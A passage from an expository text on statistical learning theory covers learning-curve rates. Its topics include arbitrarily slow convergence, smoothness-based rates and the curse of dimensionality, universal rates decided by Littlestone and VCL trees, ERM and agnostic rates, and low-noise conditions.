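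Here too the source depends on n, but Cover showed in 1968 that learning can also be slow when the source is fixed. For any learner and any β > 0, there is a distribution on which the excess error rate exceeds n^(−β) at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, extended this to every sequence aₙ that tends to zero. In a later version, the error is at least aₙ at *every* n, provided the sequence never increases and starts no higher than 1/16.

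The construction uses the positive integers as inputs, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …, and again labels them by coin tosses. A sample of n examples contains at most n different inputs. The unseen inputs therefore have total probability at least

T(n) = pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …,

and the learner gets half of that wrong on average. The remaining freedom is in how slowly T(n) falls. For example, probabilities with T(n) = 1/log₂(n + 2) are perfectly legitimate, and the most common input then has probability 0.37. The average error rate is at least 0.025 after a million examples. To halve that lower bound, the learner needs about 10^12 examples, the square of the previous number.

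The proof still needs a single labelling that works for every n, because the coin tosses that give the learner a high error rate at n = 100 might not do so at n = 1,000. It makes T(n) at least 8aₙ and also at least 32n·pₙ₊₁, which spreads the unseen probability over many low-probability inputs. The learner's lucky and unlucky guesses on these inputs then average out, so its error rate falls below 2aₙ with probability at most e^(−2n). Over all n, these probabilities sum to less than 0.16. Some single labelling therefore keeps the error rate at or above 2aₙ at every n with probability above 0.84, so the expected error rate is at least aₙ at every n.

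The labelling depends on the learner but not on n, so the result rules out a universal rate as well as a uniform one. If a learner had the universal rate 1/n over all distributions, its error on each source would be at most some constant divided by n. But on some source its error stays above a multiple of 1/log n, which eventually exceeds any such bound. This is compatible with Stone's theorem, because a consistent learner's error still tends to zero on that source.

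Assumptions about the inputs alone do not restore a rate. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the interval is divided into pieces of lengths p₁, p₂, …, each with a single label, learning is as hard as before. The difficulty comes from the target, which switches between 0 and 1 on ever shorter pieces.

Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, proved that every method of estimating the noise floor, the lowest achievable squared error, converges arbitrarily slowly on some distribution. So when a learning curve flattens, an experimenter can't establish that the remaining error is noise without making assumptions about the data distribution.

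### The rate that smoothness buys

To get a rate, one has to limit how fast the target can change. The simplest limit is the Lipschitz condition,

|m(x) − m(z)| ≤ C·‖x − z‖ for all x and z,

which corresponds to smoothness s = 1. Suppose also that the inputs lie in the unit cube [0, 1]^D, that the label noise has variance at most σ², and that |m| ≤ M. Györfi derives the rate for the partitioning estimate with cubes of side h roughly as follows.

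1. **Bias.** Two points in the same cube are at most h√D apart, so m differs between them by at most Ch√D. Averaging over the cube therefore adds at most DC²h² to the squared error.
2. **Variance.** A cube with probability q contains about nq examples, and the average of their labels has variance of about σ²/(nq). A careful calculation gives at most 2σ²/(nq). A new input lands in the cube with probability q, so the cube contributes at most q·2σ²/(nq) = 2σ²/n. There are h^(−D) cubes, which makes 2σ²/(nh^D) in total.
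3. **Empty cubes.** The estimate is zero in a cube without examples, at a cost of at most M². A new input lands in a given cube that the sample missed with probability q(1 − q)^n, which is at most 1/(en). All the cubes together add at most M²/(enh^D).

With V = 2σ² + M²/e, the expected error is at most

V/(nh^D) + DC²h².

Small cubes make the first term large and big cubes the second. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h^(D+2) = V/(2C²n), so the best side length shrinks as n^(−1/(D+2)). Both terms are then proportional to h², and the error bound is

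**(D + 2)·C²·(V/(2C²n))^(2/(D+2)), which is of order n^(−2/(D+2)).**

The probability q cancels in step 2. The estimate is poor in a cube where inputs rarely land, but few new inputs land there either. The bound is therefore the same for any distribution of inputs within the unit cube.

Smoother targets allow a faster rate. Write s = q + γ, with q a whole number and 0 < γ ≤ 1. A function has smoothness s if its partial derivatives of order q exist and change by at most C‖x − z‖^γ between x and z. A learner that fits a polynomial in each neighbourhood, rather than a constant, can then bring the squared bias down to order h^(2s). Balancing this against 1/(nh^D) gives

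**error of order n^(−2s/(2s+D)).**

Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* showed in 1982 that no learner can guarantee a better exponent. (He stated the rate for unsquared error, so his exponent is half of this one.) The proof of the lower bound divides the space into cubes of side h and uses targets with a bump of height about h^s in each cube, pointing up or down at random. Each cube receives about nh^D examples, and noise hides the direction of its bump unless nh^D·h^(2s) is large. When h is of order n^(−1/(2s+D)), the learner gets a fixed fraction of the directions wrong, and each mistake adds a squared error of about h^(2s), averaged over the cube. The bumps become finer as n grows, so the bad target changes with n. Antos and Lugosi criticise minimax lower bounds for this reason, because such bounds do not show how the error falls on one fixed target.

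### The curse of dimensionality

The dimension D appears in the denominator of the exponent, so for Lipschitz targets, halving the bound takes 2^((D+2)/2) times as many examples. The usual name for this result is the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase from the mathematician Richard Bellman.

| D | Exponent, s = 1 | Factor by which n must grow to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
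| 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 64 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 784 | 0.0025 | 2^393, or about 2 × 10^118 |

The last row has the dimension of an MNIST image. At n = 60,000, the size of the training set, the factor n^(−2/786) is 0.972, so the whole dataset improves the bound by less than 3% over a single example. Halving each side of the cube produces 2^784 cells, or about 10^236, and a sample of any realistic size leaves nearly all of them empty. The exponent would reach 1/2 only if the target had smoothness s = D/2 = 392.

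Removing label noise barely improves the rate in high dimension. Kohler (2013), in *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems*, considered a learner that can choose its inputs and sees the exact value of m at each. The best guaranteed rate for the average absolute error is then n^(−s/D), compared with n^(−s/(2s+D)) for noisy labels at random inputs. With s = 1, this raises the exponent from 1/3 to 1 when D = 1, but only from 1/786 to 1/784 when D = 784. Cleaner labels help so little in high dimension because the learner mainly lacks examples near the point where it must predict.

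The nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 has a similar exponent, although it is not universally consistent and its error generally levels off above the Bayes error. According to *Asymptotic Slowing Down of the Nearest-Neighbor Classifier* (1990), the error rate approaches its limit as n^(−2/D) when the densities are smooth, and the exponent is largely the same for all such distributions. In one dimension this agrees with Cover's 1968 result. Psaltis et al. note in *On the Finite Sample Performance of the Nearest Neighbor Classifier* that without smoothness, convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in one dimension.

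Smoothness also lets us estimate the noise floor at a known rate. Devroye and colleagues pair each example with a close neighbour and take half the average squared difference between their labels. For bounded labels and a Lipschitz target, the estimate's expected absolute error is of order n^(−1/2) in three or four dimensions and n^(−2/D) when the dimension D is five or more. With 784 coordinates, that guarantee is almost as weak as the one for learning the target.

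### What "distribution-free" covers

In this literature "distribution-free" refers mostly to the inputs. Stone's 1982 theorem assumed that the inputs have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. Later proofs removed this assumption, so the inputs may cluster, repeat or lie on a curve. *Optimal global rates of convergence for nonparametric regression with unbounded data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk, 2005) also removed the requirement that the inputs stay in a bounded region. For bounded targets with s ≤ 1, a kernel estimate whose window widens away from the origin keeps the rate n^(−2s/(2s+D)), provided ‖x‖^b has a bounded mean for some b > 2s. If we require a bounded mean only for some b < 2s, no estimate attains the rate for all the distributions allowed, because too much probability can lie in remote regions where examples are sparse.

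The target, by contrast, must satisfy a strong condition that the sample cannot confirm. Any finite set of noisy labels is compatible with both a smooth function and one that oscillates wildly between the examples. In *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, Spiegelman and Sacks (1980) proved universal consistency for window estimates without conditions, but obtained a rate only "under some restrictions". A practitioner who quotes the rate is therefore relying on a belief about the target.

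Under that condition, the theory explains why learning can be slow in high dimension. If all we know about a target is that it is Lipschitz in 784 coordinates, no algorithm can guarantee useful accuracy from a feasible sample. Measured learning curves on image data fall far faster than the bound's rate of n^(−0.0025), so the data must have some helpful property besides a Lipschitz target.

The theorem doesn't identify that property, because its exponent contains only D and s. The constant C can differ between sources, but on log-log axes it shifts the bound up or down without changing its slope. In high dimension this shift can matter more than any feasible amount of data. For D = 784, halving C divides the bound by almost four if V stays the same. Achieving the same improvement with data alone would take 2^784 times as many examples.

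Two sources can share D, s and C and still have very different learning curves. Let the target in both be m(x) = x₁, the first of 784 coordinates, with noise of variance 0.25. In one source, the inputs are uniform over the cube. In the other, x₁ is uniform on [0, 1] and the remaining coordinates are always zero, so the inputs lie along one edge and have intrinsic dimension 1. Suppose we fit a partitioning estimate to data from each source, choosing the best h for each sample size.

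On the edge, only 1/h cells ever receive an input. The variance is about 0.25/(nh) and the squared bias is h²/12, so with the best h the error falls as n^(−2/3), from about 0.0033 at n = 1,000 to 0.000033 at n = 1,000,000. When inputs fill the whole cube, dividing it at all leaves almost every cell empty, so the best choice is to predict one overall average. The error then stays near 1/12, or 0.083, at both sample sizes. The smoothness theorem gives the exponent 2/786 for both sources.

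## Rates that hold for each distribution separately

The constants in the smoothness theorem must work for every source at once, but in the universal guarantee of Bousquet and colleagues they can depend on the source, which stays fixed as data are added. Earlier authors had proved exponential rates for some algorithms, including kernel methods and stochastic gradient descent, but only under extra assumptions about how clearly the source separates the labels. Bousquet and colleagues wanted a theory that, like the VC theory, covers every class and every realizable source.

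They call R the **optimal rate** of a class if some learner has the universal rate R and no learner beats it. The second condition means that every learner meets some realizable source on which its expected error is at least C·R(cn) at infinitely many sample sizes. Their main theorem is a trichotomy. Apart from trivial classes with fewer than three rules, and subject to a mild technical condition, the optimal rate of every class is one of the following:

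- **exponential**, e^(−n);
- **linear**, 1/n;
- **arbitrarily slow**, which means that some learner's error tends to zero on every realizable source, but no rate holds for all of them.

No class has an optimal rate of 1/n², e^(−√n) or n^(−1/2). In the realizable setting, VC theory gives either a uniform rate of 1/n or no uniform guarantee.

### Littlestone trees and VCL trees

Two kinds of tree determine which rate a class has. In a **Littlestone tree**, each node carries one input and has two branches, for the labels 0 and 1. Along every path from the root, some rule in the class must give all the labels on that path. Here are the first three levels of such a tree for threshold rules on [0, 1]:

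```
                    1/2
              0 /         \ 1
            3/4             1/4
          0 / \ 1         0 / \ 1
         7/8   5/8       3/8   1/8
```

If 1/2 has label 0 and 3/4 has label 1, the cut lies between them, and the next input is the midpoint, 5/8. Any interval can be halved again, so this tree continues forever. The class still has VC dimension 1, because shattering requires the same set of inputs for every labelling, whereas each input in a Littlestone tree can depend on the earlier labels.

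A **VCL tree** (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone) has bigger nodes further down. The root carries one input, each node on the next level carries two, each node on the level after that carries three, and so on. A node with k inputs has 2^k branches, one for every labelling of them. Again, some rule must agree with each path. For the class of intervals on the line, which give label 1 inside and 0 outside, a tree with two levels looks like this:

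```
                     5
             0 /           \ 1
          {7, 9}           {3, 7}
       00  01  10  11   00  01  10  11
```

Suppose 5 has label 1. Intervals that contain 5 can include or leave out 3 and 7 independently, so all four branches on the right are possible. A third level would need three inputs that intervals shatter, but no such three exist. In general, a class with VC dimension v has no VCL tree with more than v levels. The class of all rules on the positive integers has an infinite VCL tree, with the nodes {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on.

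Bousquet and colleagues proved that these trees decide the rate:

| Infinite Littlestone tree? | Infinite VCL tree? | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | e^(−n) |
| yes | no | 1/n |
| yes | yes | arbitrarily slow |

Only an infinite Littlestone tree counts, and a class can have Littlestone trees of every finite depth without having an infinite one. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (2026) notes that a related number, the VCL dimension, governs the linear term of the learning curve.

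### Finite classes

A finite class has no infinite Littlestone tree, since each further level needs more rules. Its exponential rate also has a short direct proof. Fix a realizable source, and let ε be the smallest positive error of any rule in H. By the same union bound as in the VC theory, some rule with positive error fits all n examples with probability at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. Otherwise, every rule that fits the sample has error zero. An error rate never exceeds 1, so for any form of ERM,

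**E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ |H|(1 − ε)^n ≤ |H|·e^(−εn).**

The exponential bound depends on the source through ε, which stays fixed as n grows. The uniform bound must hold at each n for every source, however small its ε, so the same union bound gives only (1 + ln|H|)/n. With 1,000 rules and ε = 0.01, the exponential bound at n = 1,000 is 0.043, which is worse than the uniform bound of 0.0079. The two bounds cross at about 1,200 examples, and at n = 2,000 the exponential bound is 0.000002, while the uniform bound is 0.0040.

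No learner can guarantee an error that falls faster than exponentially for every distribution. Suppose two rules agree at an input x and disagree at x′, and each input has probability 1/2. A sample of n examples omits x′ with probability 2^(−n), and the learner must then guess its label. Averaged over the two possible labels, the expected error is at least 2^(−n−2), so at least one of the labels gives an expected error this large for infinitely many n.

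### Integers, real numbers and an infinite VC dimension

The result is different when the inputs and the cut are positive integers. If the root of a Littlestone tree is 8 and its label is 1, the cut is one of 1 to 8. Only eight rules remain, so this branch has at most three further levels. A root of 1,024 allows ten further levels, and larger roots allow more without limit, but any given root limits this branch to a finite depth. There is therefore no infinite Littlestone tree, and the optimal rate is exponential. On the real line, the halving tree above is an infinite Littlestone tree, but the VC dimension is finite, so there is no infinite VCL tree. The optimal rate is therefore 1/n.

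Schuurmans discovered this difference in 1997. He studied chains, which are classes where, for any two rules, one gives label 1 wherever the other does. He proved that a chain has an exponential universal rate exactly when it contains no infinite dense part, meaning an infinite set of rules in which another rule lies between any two. The thresholds at rational numbers form such a set, while the thresholds at integers contain none. For chains with a dense part, he showed that no learner beats n^(−(1+ε)) for any ε > 0, and he sharpened this bound to 1/n under further conditions. Bousquet and colleagues proved the 1/n bound for all chains with a dense part and answered his question about a criterion for classes that are not chains.

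A class can also have infinite VC dimension and still be exponentially learnable. One such class splits the inputs into separate blocks, with k inputs in block k, and contains every rule that gives label 1 to some of the inputs in a single block and 0 to everything else. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and no learner has a uniform guarantee. But one example with label 1 reveals the block and leaves only finitely many rules, so the class has no infinite Littlestone tree.

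A simple learner attains the exponential rate here. It predicts 1 on inputs it has seen with label 1 and 0 on all others. The target has finitely many positive inputs, and the learner errs only on those missing from the sample. An input with probability p is missing from a sample of n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so the rarest positive input eventually determines the rate. If the distribution is uniform over a block of a million inputs, half of them positive, the expected error is 0.5 × (1 − 10^(−6))^n, which is 0.4995 after 1,000 examples and 0.00002 after ten million. Larger blocks delay the fall further, so no guarantee holds uniformly over all distributions.

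Bousquet and colleagues also give less artificial examples. Half-spaces on real coordinates have the optimal rate 1/n, like thresholds. If the coordinates are natural numbers and all the weights are positive, the rate becomes exponential. The rate is also exponential for rules that test whether an input satisfies a fixed number of linear equations in given features. Each informative positive example reduces the dimension of the set of possible equations, which is why these rules can be learned so quickly.

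### From a game to a predictor

The proof that a class without an infinite Littlestone tree has an exponential rate constructs a learner from a game.

1. **The game.** In each round, an adversary names an input and the learner gives it a label. The learner wins as soon as no rule in the class agrees with all the labels so far, and the adversary wins if play never ends. An infinite Littlestone tree is a winning strategy for the adversary. David Gale and Frank Stewart showed in 1953 that in a game of this type, where one player can only win after finitely many rounds, one of the two players has a winning strategy. Without an infinite tree, that player must be the learner.
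2. **The predictor.** For each new input, find the label that the winning strategy would choose and predict the opposite. If the prediction is correct, leave the game where it is. If it is wrong, the strategy's label was the true one, so enter this input in the game and move to the next round. Infinitely many mistakes would lead to a position where no rule fits the true labels, which is impossible for realizable data. The predictor therefore makes only finitely many mistakes.
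3. **The vote.** The last mistake may come very late, so finitely many mistakes do not imply an exponential rate. But for some batch size t, a predictor trained on t examples has error exactly zero with probability above 3/4. Divide the sample into batches of size t, train a predictor on each, and take a majority vote. The vote can be wrong only if about half the predictors have positive error, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of batches.
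4. **The batch size.** A suitable t depends on the unknown source. The learner therefore trains on batches from the first half of the data and tests on the second half. It chooses the smallest t for which fewer than a quarter of the predictors make any mistake in the test.

For thresholds on the positive integers, the predictor in step 2 can predict 0 until it receives an input x with label 1. That first mistake leaves at most x possible rules. From then on, it predicts the label that most of the remaining rules give, so each further mistake eliminates at least half of them. If x = 1,000, it makes at most ten mistakes in total.

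The linear case uses a game with VCL trees. If no infinite VCL tree exists, the learner can find a number k and, for any k inputs, a pattern of labels that the source never produces. The data then behave as if they came from a class of VC dimension below k. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had already shown how to predict in such a class with error of order k/n. Because k and the time needed to find it are random, the learner again takes a vote over batches.

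### Four rates for ERM

In the VC theory, every form of ERM is within a logarithm of optimal. This is no longer true for universal rates. Hanneke and Xu asked in 2024 what rate a class guarantees in the realizable setting if ERM breaks ties in the worst way, and found four possibilities for classes that ERM can learn:

- **e^(−n)** if the class is finite;
- **1/n** if it is infinite but has no infinite "star-eluder sequence";
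- **log(n)/n** if it has such a sequence and finite VC dimension;
- **arbitrarily slow** if its VC dimension is infinite.

Roughly, a star-eluder sequence consists of larger and larger groups of inputs. For every input in a group, some rule disagrees with the target at that input but agrees with it on the rest of the group and on all earlier groups.

Thresholds on the positive integers show how ERM loses its exponential rate. Let every label be 0, and let the input i have probability 2^(−i). No rule in the class gives 0 everywhere, but the source is realizable because the error approaches zero as the cut moves outward. ERM must place the cut beyond the largest input it has seen. If it chooses the next integer, it mislabels every input from there on, and its expected error is about 0.72/n. The game-based predictor gives 0 everywhere and has no error on this source.

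The problem is slightly worse for rules that give label 1 to a single integer. When all labels are 0, ERM must give label 1 to an unseen input, and in the worst case it picks the most probable one. If m inputs are equally likely, a sample of size n typically misses at least one until n is about m·ln(m). At that point each input has probability 1/m, or about ln(n)/n, which explains the logarithm in the rate.

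Bousquet and colleagues get arbitrarily slow rates by using blocks of 2, 4, 8, … inputs and rules that give label 1 to at least half of one block. If all labels are 0, a badly chosen ERM rule can give label 1 to the unseen half of a block that still carries substantial probability. The memoriser from the earlier block example would again have error zero. In this example, requiring the learner to output a rule from the class changes an exponential learning curve into an arbitrarily slow one.

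### Noisy labels

In January 2026, Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to the agnostic setting. There are now four optimal rates, and apart from a separate case for finite classes, the same trees decide between them:

- **e^(−n)** if the class is finite;
- **e^(−o(n))** if it is infinite but has no infinite Littlestone tree;
- **o(n^(−1/2))** if it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree;
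- **arbitrarily slow** if it has an infinite VCL tree.

The two middle rates, e^(−o(n)) and o(n^(−1/2)), describe limits rather than specific rates. For any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log(n), some learner has the universal rate e^(−ψ(n)), but no learner has an exponential rate on every source. For o(n^(−1/2)), some learner's excess error, multiplied by √n, tends to zero on every source, but no specific rate faster than n^(−1/2), such as 1/(√n·log n), holds on every source.

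Hanneke and Xu established the agnostic rates for ERM in 2025. They are e^(−n) for finite classes, o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow for classes of infinite VC dimension. The table combines the four sets of results. "ERM" again means ERM with the worst way of breaking ties.

| Class | Realizable, best learner | Realizable, ERM | Agnostic, best learner | Agnostic, ERM |
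|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class (at least three rules) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the integers 1, 2, … | e^(−n) | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Single integers | e^(−n) | log(n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Half-planes | 1/n | log(n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| At least half of one block | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) | arbitrarily slow |

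Noise greatly changes the constants even where the rate stays exponential. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) proves a bound for a finite class of M functions under squared error, with labels and predictions between 0 and 1. ERM picks a function with positive excess error with probability at most M·e^(−Δ²n/8), where Δ is the smallest positive excess error in the class. With M = 1,000 and Δ = 0.01, this bound drops below 1 at about 550,000 examples, while the noiseless bound with ε = 0.01 does so at about 690.

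### One learner for both guarantees

Høgsgaard and colleagues mainly ask whether one learner can have both an exponential universal rate and the best uniform rate. For a finite class of M functions under squared error, the best uniform rate is ln(M)/n. ERM doesn't reach it, because any learner that must output a single function from the class sometimes picks wrongly between two nearly equal functions. This makes its worst-case excess error at least order √(ln(M)/n).

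Averaging predictions avoids this problem. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the constant predictions 0 and 1 each have squared error 1/2, while their average has 1/4. But some averaging methods lose the exponential rate. For example, an average of predictors trained on the first 1, 2, …, n examples always includes the poor predictors from the smallest samples. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that an existing method called Q-aggregation has both guarantees. It chooses the weights using the training errors of both the mixture and its individual predictors.

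For some countably infinite classes, no learner can have both the fastest rate on each fixed source and the best worst-case guarantee. For any function φ(n) with values of at least 4, there is such a class on which every learner has at least one of two weaknesses at infinitely many n. Either there is a fixed source on which its probability of positive excess error is at least of order e^(−cn/φ(n)), or there are sources, changing with n, on which its excess error exceeds a constant over φ(n) with constant probability. For example, with φ(n) = √n, a learner can't have both a failure probability far below e^(−c√n) on each fixed source and a worst-case error far below 1/√n. Combining a learner of each kind by Q-aggregation attains this trade-off. So on some problems, a practitioner who wants the steepest eventual curve has to give up some worst-case protection at a given sample size.

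### Infinitely many rates in regression

Which rates are possible depends on how we measure error. *Universal Rates for Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) studies real-valued labels in the realizable setting. If a prediction counts as wrong whenever it misses by more than a fixed γ, the task resembles classification and there are again three rates, up to logarithmic factors in the linear rate.

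If the loss is instead the absolute error, there are infinitely many optimal or nearly optimal rates. For every rate R(n) such that n·R(n) never decreases, Attias and colleagues construct a class that some learner learns at rate R and that no learner can learn faster than o(R(n)). For example, R(n) = n^(−0.1) qualifies because n·R(n) = n^(0.9) increases. So many rates are possible because the absolute loss depends on the size of the differences between competing labels, which can shrink at different speeds further down a tree.

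Slow power laws can therefore be near-optimal rates. But the exponent in this construction comes from a specially built hypothesis class, so it does not explain why one network, with the same hypothesis class throughout, learns two datasets with different exponents.

### What the constants leave open

A universal rate does not restrict any finite part of a learning curve. For example, if C = e^(1,000,000), any errors over the first million examples satisfy the exponential bound C·e^(−n).

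The threshold example shows this with an ordinary learner. If the half-width of the gap is g = 0.000001, the midpoint learner's curve is exponential in the long run, but at n = 10,000 its expected error is 0.000049, compared with 0.00005 for a source with no gap. A power law fitted to the errors at n = 1,000 and n = 10,000 would have an exponent of 1.01. Even at n = 100,000, the error is only 18% lower than for the source with no gap. The steep decline becomes obvious only after about a million examples.

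Rounding the inputs to six decimal places makes thresholds on [0, 1] a finite class and changes the optimal rate from 1/n to e^(−n), though perhaps no feasible experiment could detect the difference. Every class that a computer can represent in a fixed amount of memory is finite. A network with a million 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^(32,000,000) rules, so it formally belongs to the exponential case. But the union bound for that class falls below 1 only after about 22 million/ε examples, where ε may be tiny. The idealised infinite class may therefore describe the learning curve over the first billion examples better than the finite one.

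The trichotomy seems to fit Cohn and Tesauro's experiments. Half-spaces on 50 binary inputs form a finite class, whose optimal rate is exponential, while half-spaces on real inputs have the rate 1/n. Cohn and Tesauro measured curves of both kinds. However, their samples were far too small for the proof of the finite case to give a useful bound. For real inputs, the theorem guarantees that some source keeps a learner near 1/n, but that may not be the source they used. The agreement is suggestive, but the theorem doesn't predict either measured curve.

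### Measured power laws

In the realizable trichotomy, no class has an optimal rate such as n^(−0.1). If the class has no infinite VCL tree, some learner has error at most C/n on every realizable source, so that learner's curve cannot follow n^(−0.1) indefinitely. In the agnostic theory, such a class has a learner whose excess error eventually falls below any multiple of n^(−1/2). A curve that falls as n^(−0.1) indefinitely must therefore come from a suboptimal learner or from a class with an infinite VCL tree.

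The theory gives no exponent for a class with an infinite VCL tree. Novikov's memorising learner has the exponent 1 − 1/a, where a measures how quickly the situations become rarer. With a = 2 the exponent is 0.5, and with a = 1.11 it is about 0.1. If any labelling of the situations is possible, both sources belong to the same class, whose optimal rate is arbitrarily slow. The frequencies of the situations determine the two exponents but do not appear in the theorem. A power law measured over a limited range could also be the early part of a curve that later becomes linear or exponential, as in the threshold example.

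### What the theory offers designers of learners

Hanneke and Moran also value universal rates because they can motivate the design of better algorithms. Each class has a definite optimal rate, so the theory can distinguish learners that attain it from learners that don't. The results on ERM support this view. On the integer thresholds, a uniform analysis gives both ERM and the game-based learner a rate of 1/n, up to constants, and so provides no reason to prefer either. The universal analysis shows that the game-based learner has an exponential curve on every source, while ERM's curve can decay as slowly as 1/n.

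*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a seller who must set one price for one item after seeing n past buyers' valuations. The loss is the expected revenue the seller forgoes. Suppose every buyer values the item at either 1 or 2, and the probability of 2 is 1/2 + δ for some δ > 0. The price 2 then earns 2δ more than the price 1 on average. A seller who chooses the price that would have earned more from the past buyers picks the wrong one with probability at most e^(−2δ²n), so the expected loss is at most 2δ·e^(−2δ²n). For each fixed δ, this bound falls exponentially in n. If δ can change with n, the bound can be as large as about 0.61/√n, which it reaches at δ = 1/(2√n).

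Two-point sources like these are the standard hard cases in the distribution-free theory of pricing. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the rate e^(−o(n)) is achievable for a larger family of sources, those where the possible valuations are separate points with no accumulation point (such as whole numbers of cents) and some finite price earns the highest expected revenue. In this larger family, the loss from choosing the price with the best record need not tend to zero. A successful learner needs safeguards such as regularisation, which penalises some choices to prevent overfitting. This is a practical reason to study the guarantee for each source, even if its constants are unknown.

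The universal theory can therefore help someone choose a learner for a given class, but it is much less useful for explaining why that learner does better on one source than another. The constants C and c may differ between the sources, but the theorem doesn't connect them to anything we could measure, such as label noise or input dimension.

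## Rates from label noise and the dimension of the data

Statisticians instead start from a property of the data distribution, such as how often a label is close to a coin toss or how many directions the inputs vary in, and derive a rate that depends on it.

### Counting the labellings that a source produces

The last step of the VC proof replaces the number of labellings on the pool of 2n examples with the maximum, Π(2n). If we average over pools drawn from P instead, every rule that makes no training errors satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

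**er(h) ≤ (2/n)·[log₂ E N(2n) + log₂(2/δ)],**

where N(2n) is the number of labellings on a random pool. The first logarithm is known as the annealed entropy. The **VC entropy** is the expected value of log N(2n), which is never larger, and it is the quantity in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's condition for uniform convergence under a single distribution.

For half-spaces on 784 coordinates, the distribution-free bound at n = 60,000 was about 0.23. If only the first coordinate varies, the inputs lie on a line, and half-spaces can label m of them in at most 2m ways, so the bound drops to 0.0008.

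But if the inputs have a density in all 784 dimensions, there is no gain. Half-spaces produce their maximum number of labellings on every set of points in general position. The VC entropy also does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for a clean source and a noisy one with the same inputs.

Vayatis and Azencott mention this route but, as described earlier, adapt the exponent of the VC bound instead. Let p be the probability closest to 1/2 that any event can have under the distributions allowed. Apart from a small correction, their exponent is n times

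(p + ε)·ln((p + ε)/p) + (1 − p − ε)·ln((1 − p − ε)/(1 − p)),

which is about ε²/(2p(1 − p)) for small ε. The factor multiplying ε²n is then 2 for p = 1/2, about 5.6 for p = 0.1 and about 50 for p = 0.01. In effect, the event's actual variance p(1 − p) replaces its largest possible value, 1/4. Wu and Zhang (2017), in *Distribution-dependent concentration inequalities for tighter generalization bounds*, continue this line of work with inequalities for quantities that are bounded only with high probability.

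For any fixed p, the deviation still shrinks as n^(−1/2). The exponent improves only if the relevant variance shrinks as the learner gets better.

### The low-noise condition

Let m(x) again be the probability of label 1 at input x. The best possible rule, h*, predicts 1 where m(x) ≥ 1/2. A rule that disagrees with h* at x has an excess error of |2m(x) − 1| there. If m(x) = 0.51, a learner needs on the order of 10,000 labels at x to find the better prediction, but the wrong prediction adds only 0.02 to the error at x.

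In 1999 Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a condition that limits how much probability lies on such inputs. For some constants C > 0 and α ≥ 0,

**P(|m(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for all t > 0.**

When α = 0, the condition holds for every source. A larger α means fewer nearly ambiguous inputs. In the limiting case α = ∞, called a hard margin, m(x) never comes within some fixed distance of 1/2.

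Suppose that h* belongs to a finite class H. The rate for ERM then follows in three steps.

1. **Disagreement.** Let h be a rule with excess error e that disagrees with h* on inputs of total probability d. At most Ct^α of that probability lies where m(x) is within t of 1/2, and each of the other inputs costs more than 2t. Hence e ≥ 2t(d − Ct^α). Choosing t so that Ct^α = d/2 gives e ≥ td, which rearranges to d ≤ (2C)^(1/(1+α))·e^(α/(1+α)).
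2. **Variance.** The training errors of h and h* differ only on examples where the two rules disagree. The difference therefore has mean e and variance at most d/n. By Bernstein's inequality, h does at least as well as h* on the sample with probability at most exp(−ne²/(4d)).
3. **Union bound.** Let L = ln(|H|/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that ERM chooses has e² ≤ 4dL/n. Substituting the limit on d from step 1 gives

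**e ≤ (2C)^(1/(2+α))·(4L/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), which is of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).**

The exponent improves because rules with small excess error must agree with h* on most inputs, which makes their errors easier to compare with that of h*. For a VC class, v·log(n/v) replaces ln|H|.

The table applies the bound to 1,000 thresholds on [0, 1], one of them at 1/2, with δ = 0.05 and uniform inputs. The first row uses only d ≤ 1, and the last uses e = 0.8d.

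| α | Source | Exponent | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any noise | 1/2 | 0.063 | 0.0063 |
| 1 | m(x) = x | 2/3 | 0.040 | 0.0018 |
| ∞ | m(x) = 0.1 below 1/2 and 0.9 above | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |

All three rows have the same class, inputs, best rule and learner. The bounds differ by a factor of 13 at the smaller sample size and 127 at the larger one, only because of the noise.

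*Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) studies hard margins, where |2m(x) − 1| ≥ h at every input. For a VC class that contains h*, the expected excess error of ERM is at most of order √(v/n) while n is below v/h². For larger n, it is at most of order v/(nh), times a logarithm. If v = 10 and labels are right 51% of the time, then h = 0.02 and the bound switches to the faster rate at 25,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, it still falls only as 1/√n.

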